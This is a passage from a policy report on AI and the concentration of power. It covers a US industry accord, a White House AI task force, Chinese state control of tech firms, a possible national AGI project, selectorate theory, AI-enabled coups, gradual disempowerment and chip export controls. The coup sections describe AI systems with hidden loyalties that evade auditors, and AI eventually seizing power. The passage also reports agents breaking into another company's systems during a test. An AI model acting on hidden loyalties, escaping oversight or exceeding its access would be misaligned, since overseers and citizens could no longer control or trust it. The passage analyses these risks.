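| Technical and operational controls | Watch models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems | Company staff |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Company staff |
| External auditor or evaluator | Check the controls independently | An outside organization |
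| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive both sets of findings | Independent directors |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not choose a common auditor, and no testing method is required. Each company can therefore presumably choose its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The companies also agreed to develop common standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

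Board committees may have little power where one person controls the company. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. At other companies, a committee that receives an auditor's findings directly could make it harder for a chief executive to ignore bad news.

The accord could still gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public promises as deception. The signatories also agreed that their measures might later become law. But a government that relies on the companies' own promises lets them set the initial terms of any such law.

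### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will lead the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has been a Wall Street lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor. He has no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

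The other leaders include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel director Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has campaigned against AI regulation.

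The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. It will also review how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, and propose ways to improve the government's response under existing law. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Nothing in these accounts indicates that it can enforce the accord or inspect a company. Its members could do more through their own agencies, since Ferguson can open an investigation and Michael can influence contracts.

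Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, has rejected a pause and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". In a television interview, he compared his approach to aviation, where the government promoted flying and safety together, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

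The history of aviation is less encouraging than Clayton suggests. Congress removed the promotion of flying from the Federal Aviation Administration's main duties in 1996, after a crash in Florida raised doubts about whether the agency put safety first. In 1974, Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An agency that both promotes and regulates an industry tends to neglect safety when it gets in the way of promotion, and describing AI as a race between nations makes that neglect easier to justify.

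The companies also have a role in their own oversight. They check themselves under the accord, and the Force advises the president on whether that is enough. Huang, who signed the accord, also advises the president on AI. Congress has no formal role in either arrangement.

### How China's party-state controls its companies

Chinese companies have fewer ways to resist their government. China's Company Law requires them to accommodate Communist Party organizations, and the party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three party members work. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A Chinese developer that refused to help the security services with surveillance would probably break the law.

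The state can also gain influence through a tiny shareholding with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a company backed by state funds, including one linked to the internet regulator, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The seat gives the state information and an early chance to object, which may matter more than the size of the stake.

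Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI that could influence opinion. Their systems must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce calls to overthrow the state. But the final rules were milder than the first draft. They exempted AI that isn't offered to the public, and they replaced a requirement for truthful output with a call to improve accuracy. Officials apparently wanted political control without holding the industry back.

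Jack Ma's experience shows how China's party-state disciplines a company that challenges it. In October 2020 Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Ten days later, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest share sale in history. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. Alibaba accepted the penalty and publicly thanked the government for its oversight. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

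Regulators had real grounds for concern. Ant was arranging huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk, and competition authorities elsewhere have fined technology companies for similar conduct. But other founders concluded from the timing that criticism was dangerous. Regulators also acted against the ride-hailing company Didi after it sold shares in New York in 2021 despite their concerns about its data. Within days they opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove its app, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion.

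China's party-state has been better at stopping companies than at picking the ones that will succeed. In 2017 the science ministry named a "national team" for AI and assigned driverless cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. DeepSeek, the company that most alarmed Washington in 2025, was not on the list and grew out of a hedge fund.

Chinese companies have some bargaining power, because the government needs them to grow the economy and compete with the United States. As the economy slowed in 2022, officials began to promise technology companies more support. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with other business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Yet that September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, even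 though they were short of computing power. The government put independence from foreign suppliers ahead of the companies' wishes.

Trump's treatment of Anthropic at first resembled Xi's treatment of Ma, since both governments acted against a company soon after its head publicly disagreed with them. But Anthropic could sue and keep criticizing the government, and a judge publicly ruled in its favor, whereas Ma largely disappeared from view for about three months. American companies' independence therefore depends heavily on courts that will rule against the president and on officials who obey those rulings.

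### A single national project

A government that wanted complete control could combine frontier development into one national project. In 2024, Congress's advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", referring to the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. The program would have gone some way towards such a project.

The commission's detailed proposals were less radical than the name, and would have been closer to a subsidized race among private companies than to a government laboratory. The commission asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first. It did not say who would control an AGI that a company built.

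Congress has not created such a programme, and AI companies no longer need one for funding. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or a little over $30 billion in today's money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest roughly 20 times that in 2026. In November 2025 Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission applies AI to scientific research at government laboratories and leaves companies to develop frontier models. The remaining arguments for a national project are mainly about safety and control.

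In a December 2024 essay, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared having one Western AGI project with having several. They found the overall effect very uncertain but leaned against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A single project would end racing between Western companies, which could otherwise cut corners to beat each other. In the 2013 race model, with everyone's capability known and the enmity between teams at 0.5, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 45% to 23%. That would be like merging four American developers that face one Chinese rival. But if the merger convinced both countries that they were in a fight for survival and raised the enmity to 1, the risk with two teams would be 42%, and nearly all the benefit would disappear.

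A single American national project could ease the race with China or intensify it. Pooling chips and researchers might give the United States a lead large enough to slow down safely, or bureaucracy might slow the project and let China catch up. The project could also push China to pool its own chips. But two governments that each controlled a single project could agree to pause more easily than governments that first had to restrain several competing companies.

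Security is another argument for centralizing. If four projects each had an independent 20% chance of losing their best model to spies in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 59%. A single project would have a 20% chance, and the government could protect it with the methods it uses for military secrets. But a single project would attract more spies, and if that raised its risk to 59%, merging the companies would not have reduced the chance of a theft. Heavy security did not keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project. The government could also impose strict security on several companies without merging them, though this would probably cost more.

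The effect on power is clearer. With several developers, a customer who dislikes one company's terms can go elsewhere, and outsiders can compare the companies' claims. The government can replace a supplier, and a supplier can look for other customers, as Anthropic did. A single project would remove these options. Its leaders could decide which companies, agencies and allies received the best AI, and secrecy would keep most people from checking those decisions. Harry Truman learned the full details of the atomic bomb only after he became president, though he had been vice president for nearly three months. A small group inside such a project would also be well placed to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

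Supporters of centralizing reply that private companies are hardly democratic either. Voters can't remove a chief executive, whereas Congress could write a public project's charter, control its budget and require several branches of government to approve major decisions. This is a good argument if Congress would do so. The government's conduct in 2026 gives some reason for doubt, since a judge found that it had punished a developer for criticism, and the president's new AI body answers only to the White House. A project designed under those conditions might give one person control of the country's most powerful technology.

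The case for a national project also depends on whether several developers would remain close in capability. If an intelligence explosion would soon put one of them far ahead, competition wouldn't protect anyone for long. The country would then have to choose between a private monopoly and a public one, and a public monopoly with strong checks might be safer. If the leaders keep overtaking each other, as they have so far, a national project would end the competition that helps restrain them all.

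Governments could regulate AI companies without merging them into a single national project. They could require several developers to meet the same security standards, allow inspections and share safety research. This would give up some of the benefits of a single project, because the companies would still race. But a government could still merge them later if the danger grew. Breaking up a national project would be much harder, because the people running it would control the country's most capable AI and could use it to defend their position.

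## How AI could free leaders from needing other people

A president who controlled the country's best AI would, for now, still need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, employees to do their jobs and taxpayers to pay. Any of them can refuse, and sometimes a refusal decides who governs. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out. The commanders didn't do it, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

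Company executives depend on others in the same way. Google's employees pressured it into leaving Project Maven, and OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman his job back. If AI could do all these people's work, a leader could go ahead with plans they would have refused to carry out.

### Why rulers reward the people they need

Selectorate theory, which a group of American political scientists developed around 2000, explains how a ruler's dependence on others affects policy. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone who has some chance of joining the group that keeps a ruler in power, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, so the selectorate was huge, but he needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own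 clan. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope.

A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and corrupt contracts, or with public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose he has $1 billion to spend, enough to provide clinics and clean water worth $300 to each citizen. If he needs 1,000 backers, he can give each of them $1 million instead, which they would all prefer. If he needs ten million, he can give each only $100, so the clinics and clean water are a better way to keep their support. In this example, public goods become the better choice once he needs more than about 3.3 million backers, even if he doesn't care about the poor.

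The theory also explains why some supporters are more loyal than others. Suppose a backer gets 10 a year from the ruler and expects this to last ten years, for a total of 100. A challenger who needs the backer's help can offer more in the first year, but can't credibly promise to keep the backer afterwards. The backer's chance of being kept is roughly the size of the winning coalition divided by that of the selectorate. In a junta where the ruler needs nine of ten generals, that chance is 90%, so the backer can expect 81 over the remaining nine years, and the first-year offer must exceed 19. If the ruler needs half the selectorate, the offer must exceed 55. In a dictatorship that needs one citizen in a thousand, it must be almost 100. Soviet leaders benefited from this, because almost any citizen could in principle replace a disloyal official.

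If AI let machines do much of the work of police and officials, a ruler would need fewer backers. He could also readily replace anyone who deserted him with machines, as Soviet leaders could with other party members. The theory would then predict fewer public goods and more loyalty, although it was developed to explain human supporters.

The evidence for the theory is reasonable but not conclusive. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) notes that democratic leaders keep their jobs about half as long as autocrats, while people in democracies live about 14 years longer. Democracies are also richer on average, which could explain much of the difference in life expectancy. A comparison within one country avoids part of this problem. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith) finds that districts where the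 president's winning coalition was smaller got more maize vouchers and roads, while those where it was larger got better access to health care and electricity. Other political scientists have disputed some of the theory's statistical tests, and those who developed it have accepted part of the criticism.

*Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* points out that many public goods also need a capable state to plan and deliver them. AI could help by improving administration, which might let a government provide more with the same money. A long time in office probably has the opposite effect. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) finds that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in power, though the size of the winning coalition has a larger effect. A ruler whom nobody could remove would be a bad prospect because he could stay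 in power for a long time and would need only a small coalition.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence of AI strengthening a government's control over its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database built from news coverage to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They combined these events with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

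When there was more unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) in one quarter, its security agencies bought more facial recognition in the next. About 18 more events (one standard deviation) went with roughly 0.7 more contracts (a fifth of a standard deviation), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

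Places with more unrest might have bought the technology anyway, for example because they were growing quickly. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that on days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain affected whether people in a particular prefecture protested too. The police can't influence the weather, so it provides something close to a natural experiment. With this method, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases was nearly twice as large.

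The researchers used the weather again to test whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers instead measured how much unrest occurred when the weather favoured it. In prefectures with one standard deviation more of the technology, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. When police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half, but cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

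The estimate for facial recognition alone is not very precise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is a weak standard. The police didn't buy the technology at random, and the researchers could rule out only some of the other differences between prefectures as explanations.

Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs instead of patrol work. So the state needed somewhat fewer people to keep control, though it still relied on officers to interpret the results and make arrests.

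Repression also helped the suppliers. The researchers estimate that within two years of winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contracts, in similar places, came from non-security agencies. The difference between the two groups in software production is less certain, because it is not significant in one version of the analysis that accounts for company and contract size.

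A government that buys AI for political control can therefore help improve the technology, then use the improved version to strengthen that control. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation.

Their contracts also end in 2019, before modern language models, which can search people's words as well as their faces. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for tracking the journeys of Uyghurs and other people the authorities considered high-risk. The proposal is evidence that someone wanted such a system, but not that anyone built it. Democracies are buying related tools. In April 2025 the American immigration enforcement agency gave Palantir a $30 million contract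 for software to help it choose whom to deport and track who has left.

Other uses save labour without any obvious political purpose. In 2025 the British government tested an AI tool that sorts the public's responses to policy consultations, and estimated that it could save officials about 75,000 days of work a year. In the military, 20 people using Maven matched a targeting operation that had needed 2,000 in Iraq. Those 20 could still refuse to take part, but a commander would find it easier to win over 20 than 2,000.

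### Coups without supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group, or even one person, could illegitimately seize state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can also run robots able to replace soldiers.

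Coups are hard partly because they need accomplices. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. The chance that all 100 go along with it is about 0.6%. If the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 60%. Real people don't decide independently, since soldiers are more likely to stay loyal to the constitution if they expect their colleagues to. Even so, a plot that needs fewer people gives fewer people the chance to stop it.

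AI staff could be loyal to a single leader, as human staff rarely are. A civil servant may feel loyal to the law, a profession or colleagues as well as to the minister. Developers would probably face pressure to make government AI obey the law as well as the leader, but Forethought worries that leaders would still push for systems that put their own instructions first. A president might want this even without planning a coup, because obedient staff are useful for ordinary business and a president has legitimate authority to give them orders.

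It is also hard to specify what a lawful AI should do. If the president and the courts disagree about whether an order is legal, a military system that always sides with the president is dangerous. Yet many officers wouldn't want a machine to settle a constitutional dispute by itself, and a system that stopped working whenever the law was unclear might be useless in a war.

A system could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning it would seem to serve an agency while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Researchers have trained models that conceal their aims, but Forethought says current examples are crude and easy to discover. Building a hidden loyalty into a widely used model today would take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice.

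In future, AI systems might do most of a company's research. Fewer people would then be able to notice a change, and each generation of AI could pass a hidden loyalty to the next. Outside auditors might miss it if the company's AI was far better than theirs, or if they had only limited access to it. Tools for detecting hidden loyalties should improve too, but nobody knows whether they will improve fast enough.

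The remaining risk comes from exclusive access to the strongest systems. AI companies already use new models for months before selling them. Forethought expects them to restrict the most dangerous abilities further, even among their own staff, but chief executives and senior officials could demand access for themselves. A small group might then get better advice on strategy, propaganda and weaknesses in the law than all its opponents. It could use that advice to gradually weaken courts and elections, even without robot soldiers.

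Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI, though this assumes systems that use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Exclusive access would also make the other problems worse, because a leader with far better AI than anyone else could more easily hide what they were doing.

Once in power, the group could replace its remaining human allies with AI systems too. That is the main difference from past dictatorships, in which rulers, however feared, had to keep their guards and officials content. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force if AI systems kept the economy running.

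### What rivalry between countries adds

Armed forces would normally be cautious about machines that someone could turn against their own government. Forethought expects competition with foreign rivals to reduce this caution. In one of its scenarios, officials in a crisis buy robots to replace soldiers and train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" is an early sign of this reasoning, though he was not discussing coups.

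Rivalry also gives governments good reasons for secrecy. If a system can design weapons or break into foreign networks, a government has to keep it from spies. But the same secrecy can keep it from legislators, judges and journalists. A president may be right about the foreign threat when he says that national security requires limiting full access to himself and very few others, but that limit could also make it harder for anyone to check his power.

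Competition with China is also an argument for a single national project, which would leave fewer outsiders with AI good enough to check on it. If AI could give one country lasting dominance, the leader of a coup there might then dominate other countries too, though nuclear weapons make this step much less certain than the earlier ones.

Foreign rivals could also restrain a leader. If one person controlled all of an army's machines, the army would be an attractive target for enemy hackers, who would have to compromise only one chain of command. Generals therefore have a military reason to spread control, even if they care little about democracy.

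### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Citizens could also lose power without anyone planning a coup. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their people largely because they depend on their work, taxes and military service. Even dictators need most people to go along with them. As AI took over these roles, governments would have less reason to respond to what citizens wanted.

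War and economic competition helped make leaders dependent on their people. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers to compete, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues say the need for an educated population also helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, the same competition would give governments a reason to spend money on data centres instead of schools.

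People would still have the vote, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's everyday need for cooperation may matter even more than elections. A government that ignored an election result today would risk losing the cooperation of the officials, police and taxpayers it relies on. If it no longer relied on them, whether it respected the result would depend more on its own restraint.

They expect a similar change in the economy. If people earned a smaller share of all income, companies would have less reason to make things for them. Entertainment might still be cheap and plentiful, while goods that need a lot of land or energy could become unaffordable. In their most extreme scenario, AI-run markets become too fast and complex for anyone to direct, including governments. Humans would then lose power altogether, rather than a few people gaining it.

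Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument about income in The Intelligence Curse (2025). They say powerful organizations invest in people because people earn them money or can threaten their hold on power. Technology companies gave engineers free meals and did their laundry because good engineers were scarce. Governments pay for schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax.

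AI would weaken both reasons. For example, parents might still want human teachers after AI could do most jobs, but a government that got little from its citizens' work would have less reason to pay those teachers. Rivalry between countries could also make governments less generous. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't.

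### Are AI companies like oil wells?

Drago and Laine base their argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Selectorate theory offers one explanation. In a slightly simplified version of the model in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, a government's revenue is

R + N × t × f(g),

where R is income from sources such as oil and foreign aid, N is the number of taxpayers, t is the tax rate and f(g) is what each person produces. Public goods, g, make people more productive, so they also raise tax revenue. They do nothing for R.

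Suppose a government has revenue of 100 and spends 10 of it on schools. Without the schools, people would produce 20% less and pay 20% less tax. The table shows how much money the government would gain or lose by closing the schools.

| Share of revenue from oil or AI | Tax lost | Money saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 30%, as with oil in Norway | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| 75%, as with oil in Saudi Arabia | 5 | 10 | +5 |

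The oil shares come from Drago and Laine, and the other figures are invented. When the oil share is above 50%, a ruler who cares only about money gains by closing the schools.

Some public goods, such as free speech and freedom of assembly, make an economy more productive but also make a revolt easier to organize. A ruler who relies on taxes therefore loses revenue by suppressing them, while one who relies on oil loses much less. In their statistical tests, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that governments facing a threat of revolution tend to cut public goods and become more authoritarian if they have plenty of oil or aid money. Those without such income tend to do the opposite.

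But oil income doesn't always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had natural resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

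Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Omani rulers had more reason to fear their people, so they built a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, since such a government could spot most threats early and use autonomous drones against an uprising. It could also withdraw the benefits once the threat had passed. The Chinese study gives them some support, though the technology it measured reduced unrest without ending it.

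Norway avoided the problem differently, by having a stable democracy and a capable, honest civil service before it found oil. It now has a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI income works like oil income, the institutions a country has when the money arrives could matter more than the money itself.

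However, good institutions might not last. Nusrat Molla of Princeton's Andlinger Center points to studies suggesting that resource wealth weakens public institutions, because governments that don't need to tax people face less pressure to account for their spending. Norway has avoided this, but few countries start from as strong a position.

AI could make leaders either more or less dependent on their people than oil does. Oil money usually comes from foreign buyers, so an oil state can prosper even if its own people are poor. AI companies sell heavily to businesses at home, and those businesses need customers with money to spend. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and the very rich could increasingly trade with each other, which is possible but would require a very different economy from today's. They also point out that oil runs out. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other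 industries partly for that reason, and a state that got its income from AI would have less need to.

No large country depends on income from AI yet. In 2022, taxes on all companies supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the share of revenue from AI and related companies approaches the share that resource-rich countries get from oil or minerals. Officials could use this measure as a warning long before citizens had lost much influence.

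*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. The money could support people who lose their jobs, but the tax would also make the treasury more dependent on AI, and it would not give citizens back the power to withhold something the state needs.

### What might keep leaders dependent on others

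The AI needed for a coup without supporters does not exist. Forethought acknowledges this, but noted in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Robots may take longer, since existing ones can't match people at most physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. The objection that the technology doesn't exist is strongest against robot armies and weakest against surveillance and political advice, which need no robots.

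Rivals within a country might also keep each other in check. Presidents, generals, judges and company heads all have reasons to stop one another from taking over, and if each had similar AI, none would gain a decisive advantage. The leading American developers are currently close in ability, and the Pentagon can buy from several of them. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to seize power if everyone had access to the same AI abilities, but it worries that rising costs, self-improving AI or a national project could leave only one or two developers at the front.

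Even with several AI developers, a group trying to seize power wouldn't have to defeat everyone else at once. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. To stop the attempt, the other developers and branches of government would have to notice it and act together before it was over, and having equally good AI wouldn't guarantee that.

An AI system might refuse to help. Developers already train their models to turn down some requests, and one trained to uphold the law might resist an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript. But someone has to decide which orders it should refuse. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's limits on Claude as a supply chain risk, and governments that see refusal as a defect will look for more obedient systems. Leaving the choice to developers would give a few companies a veto over the armed forces,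 which would also concentrate power.

An AI that pursued its own aims would be risky to rely on in a coup. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so even a leading developer can't always control its systems. A would-be dictator who understood this risk might hold back, but one who trusted the AI too much could go ahead. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power for themselves.

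Automation could also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques two gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled, many workers might end up better off. In a simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first because people are still needed for the tasks that machines can't do, then collapse before full automation. Workers could therefore be earning more than ever shortly before they lost their bargaining power, and they would have little reason to demand protection while they could still get it.

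The people doing the remaining tasks would have a lot of influence. If machines did nearly all the work of running a country's power grid, a few thousand technicians could still shut it down by walking out. But this influence would protect the technicians more than the public. They would be what selectorate theory calls a small winning coalition, and a ruler could afford to pay them very well while neglecting everyone else.

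## Countries and regions that depend on the leaders' systems

A government that replaced its officials and soldiers with AI would depend on whoever supplied the AI. For most governments, the supplier would be American or Chinese. Such a government would have to consider what the supplier, or the supplier's government, could later demand.

### How a purchase becomes a dependence

Dependence usually starts with a sensible decision. Suppose a health ministry rents an American company's AI assistant because it is good and available immediately. The ministry's programmers then write software that works only with that company's cloud service, and the ministry stores more and more of its records on the company's computers. Within a few years, switching suppliers could cost more than the original project.

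How fast a supplier could do damage depends on the product. If chip deliveries stop, a ministry can keep using the chips in its own building and falls behind only as they age. A supplier can shut off a cloud service or closed model within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 when it obeyed the American export order of June 2026. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

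In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how governments exploit such ties. Money, goods and information travel through networks in which a few hubs handle much of the traffic. Weaponized interdependence is a government's use of its authority over a hub to coerce others. It can cut them off (the chokepoint effect) or learn what they are doing from what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect).

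A government can use a network's hub against other states only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. In 2019 Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could gather information from the system banks use to message each other and could also cut other states off from it. On the internet, the United States could gather information but had no institutions for cutting other states off.

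The United States can now both restrict other countries' access to AI chips and collect information about who buys them. American law covers many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology, and a December 2024 rule extended it to more of them, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024). Under a November 2026 rule, exporters can ship advanced chips to American-owned companies in five countries without a licence if they file monthly reports on the buyers, the final destination and the quantity, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

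### From a licence to a change of policy

The United Arab Emirates shows how export licensing can change a buyer's behaviour. Its main AI company, G42, once used equipment from China's Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. In October 2023 the US extended its chip licensing rules to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The Emirates was among them. G42 said that December that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and it then sold its Chinese shares. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

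Washington then gave G42 better access to chips. In 2025 it approved the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). In July 2026 it let G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence. But under the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the two companies must apply again to keep this status if they don't "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule doesn't define what that involves. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM, in *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), that they had never seen such a condition.

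These changes came about because the Emirates wanted American military protection as well as chips. The country had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran on the American side. A Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, presents the July decision as a reward for that help.

Malaysia gained less from cooperating. In May 2025 Washington warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere risked breaking American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A few days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 of the chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. In July Malaysia began requiring permits for anyone moving American AI chips through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip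 shipments*. The United States still put Malaysia on its list of risky destinations in November 2026.

### Chip controls and China's replies

Since 2022 the United States and China have each used the stages of the supply chain that they control.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| 2023 | Closes loopholes and covers more countries | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
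| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Controls exports of seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Extends its blacklists to companies that listed firms at least half own | Announces much wider rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the ownership rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and the mineral ban for a year |
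| January 2026 | Considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case | Later withholds approval for large-scale imports |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Extends its suspensions until January 2027 |

The 2022 US export controls depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. The next year Washington switched to a measure based on processing power, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to comply.

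American rules now score chips by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The H20 scores about 2,400 and Nvidia's newer B200 about 36,000. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory speed. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 does not.

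Chip shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government also collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States.

President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, was broader. It sorted countries into three tiers and let only 18 close allies import chips fairly freely. The Trump administration refused to enforce it and formally repealed it in November 2026.

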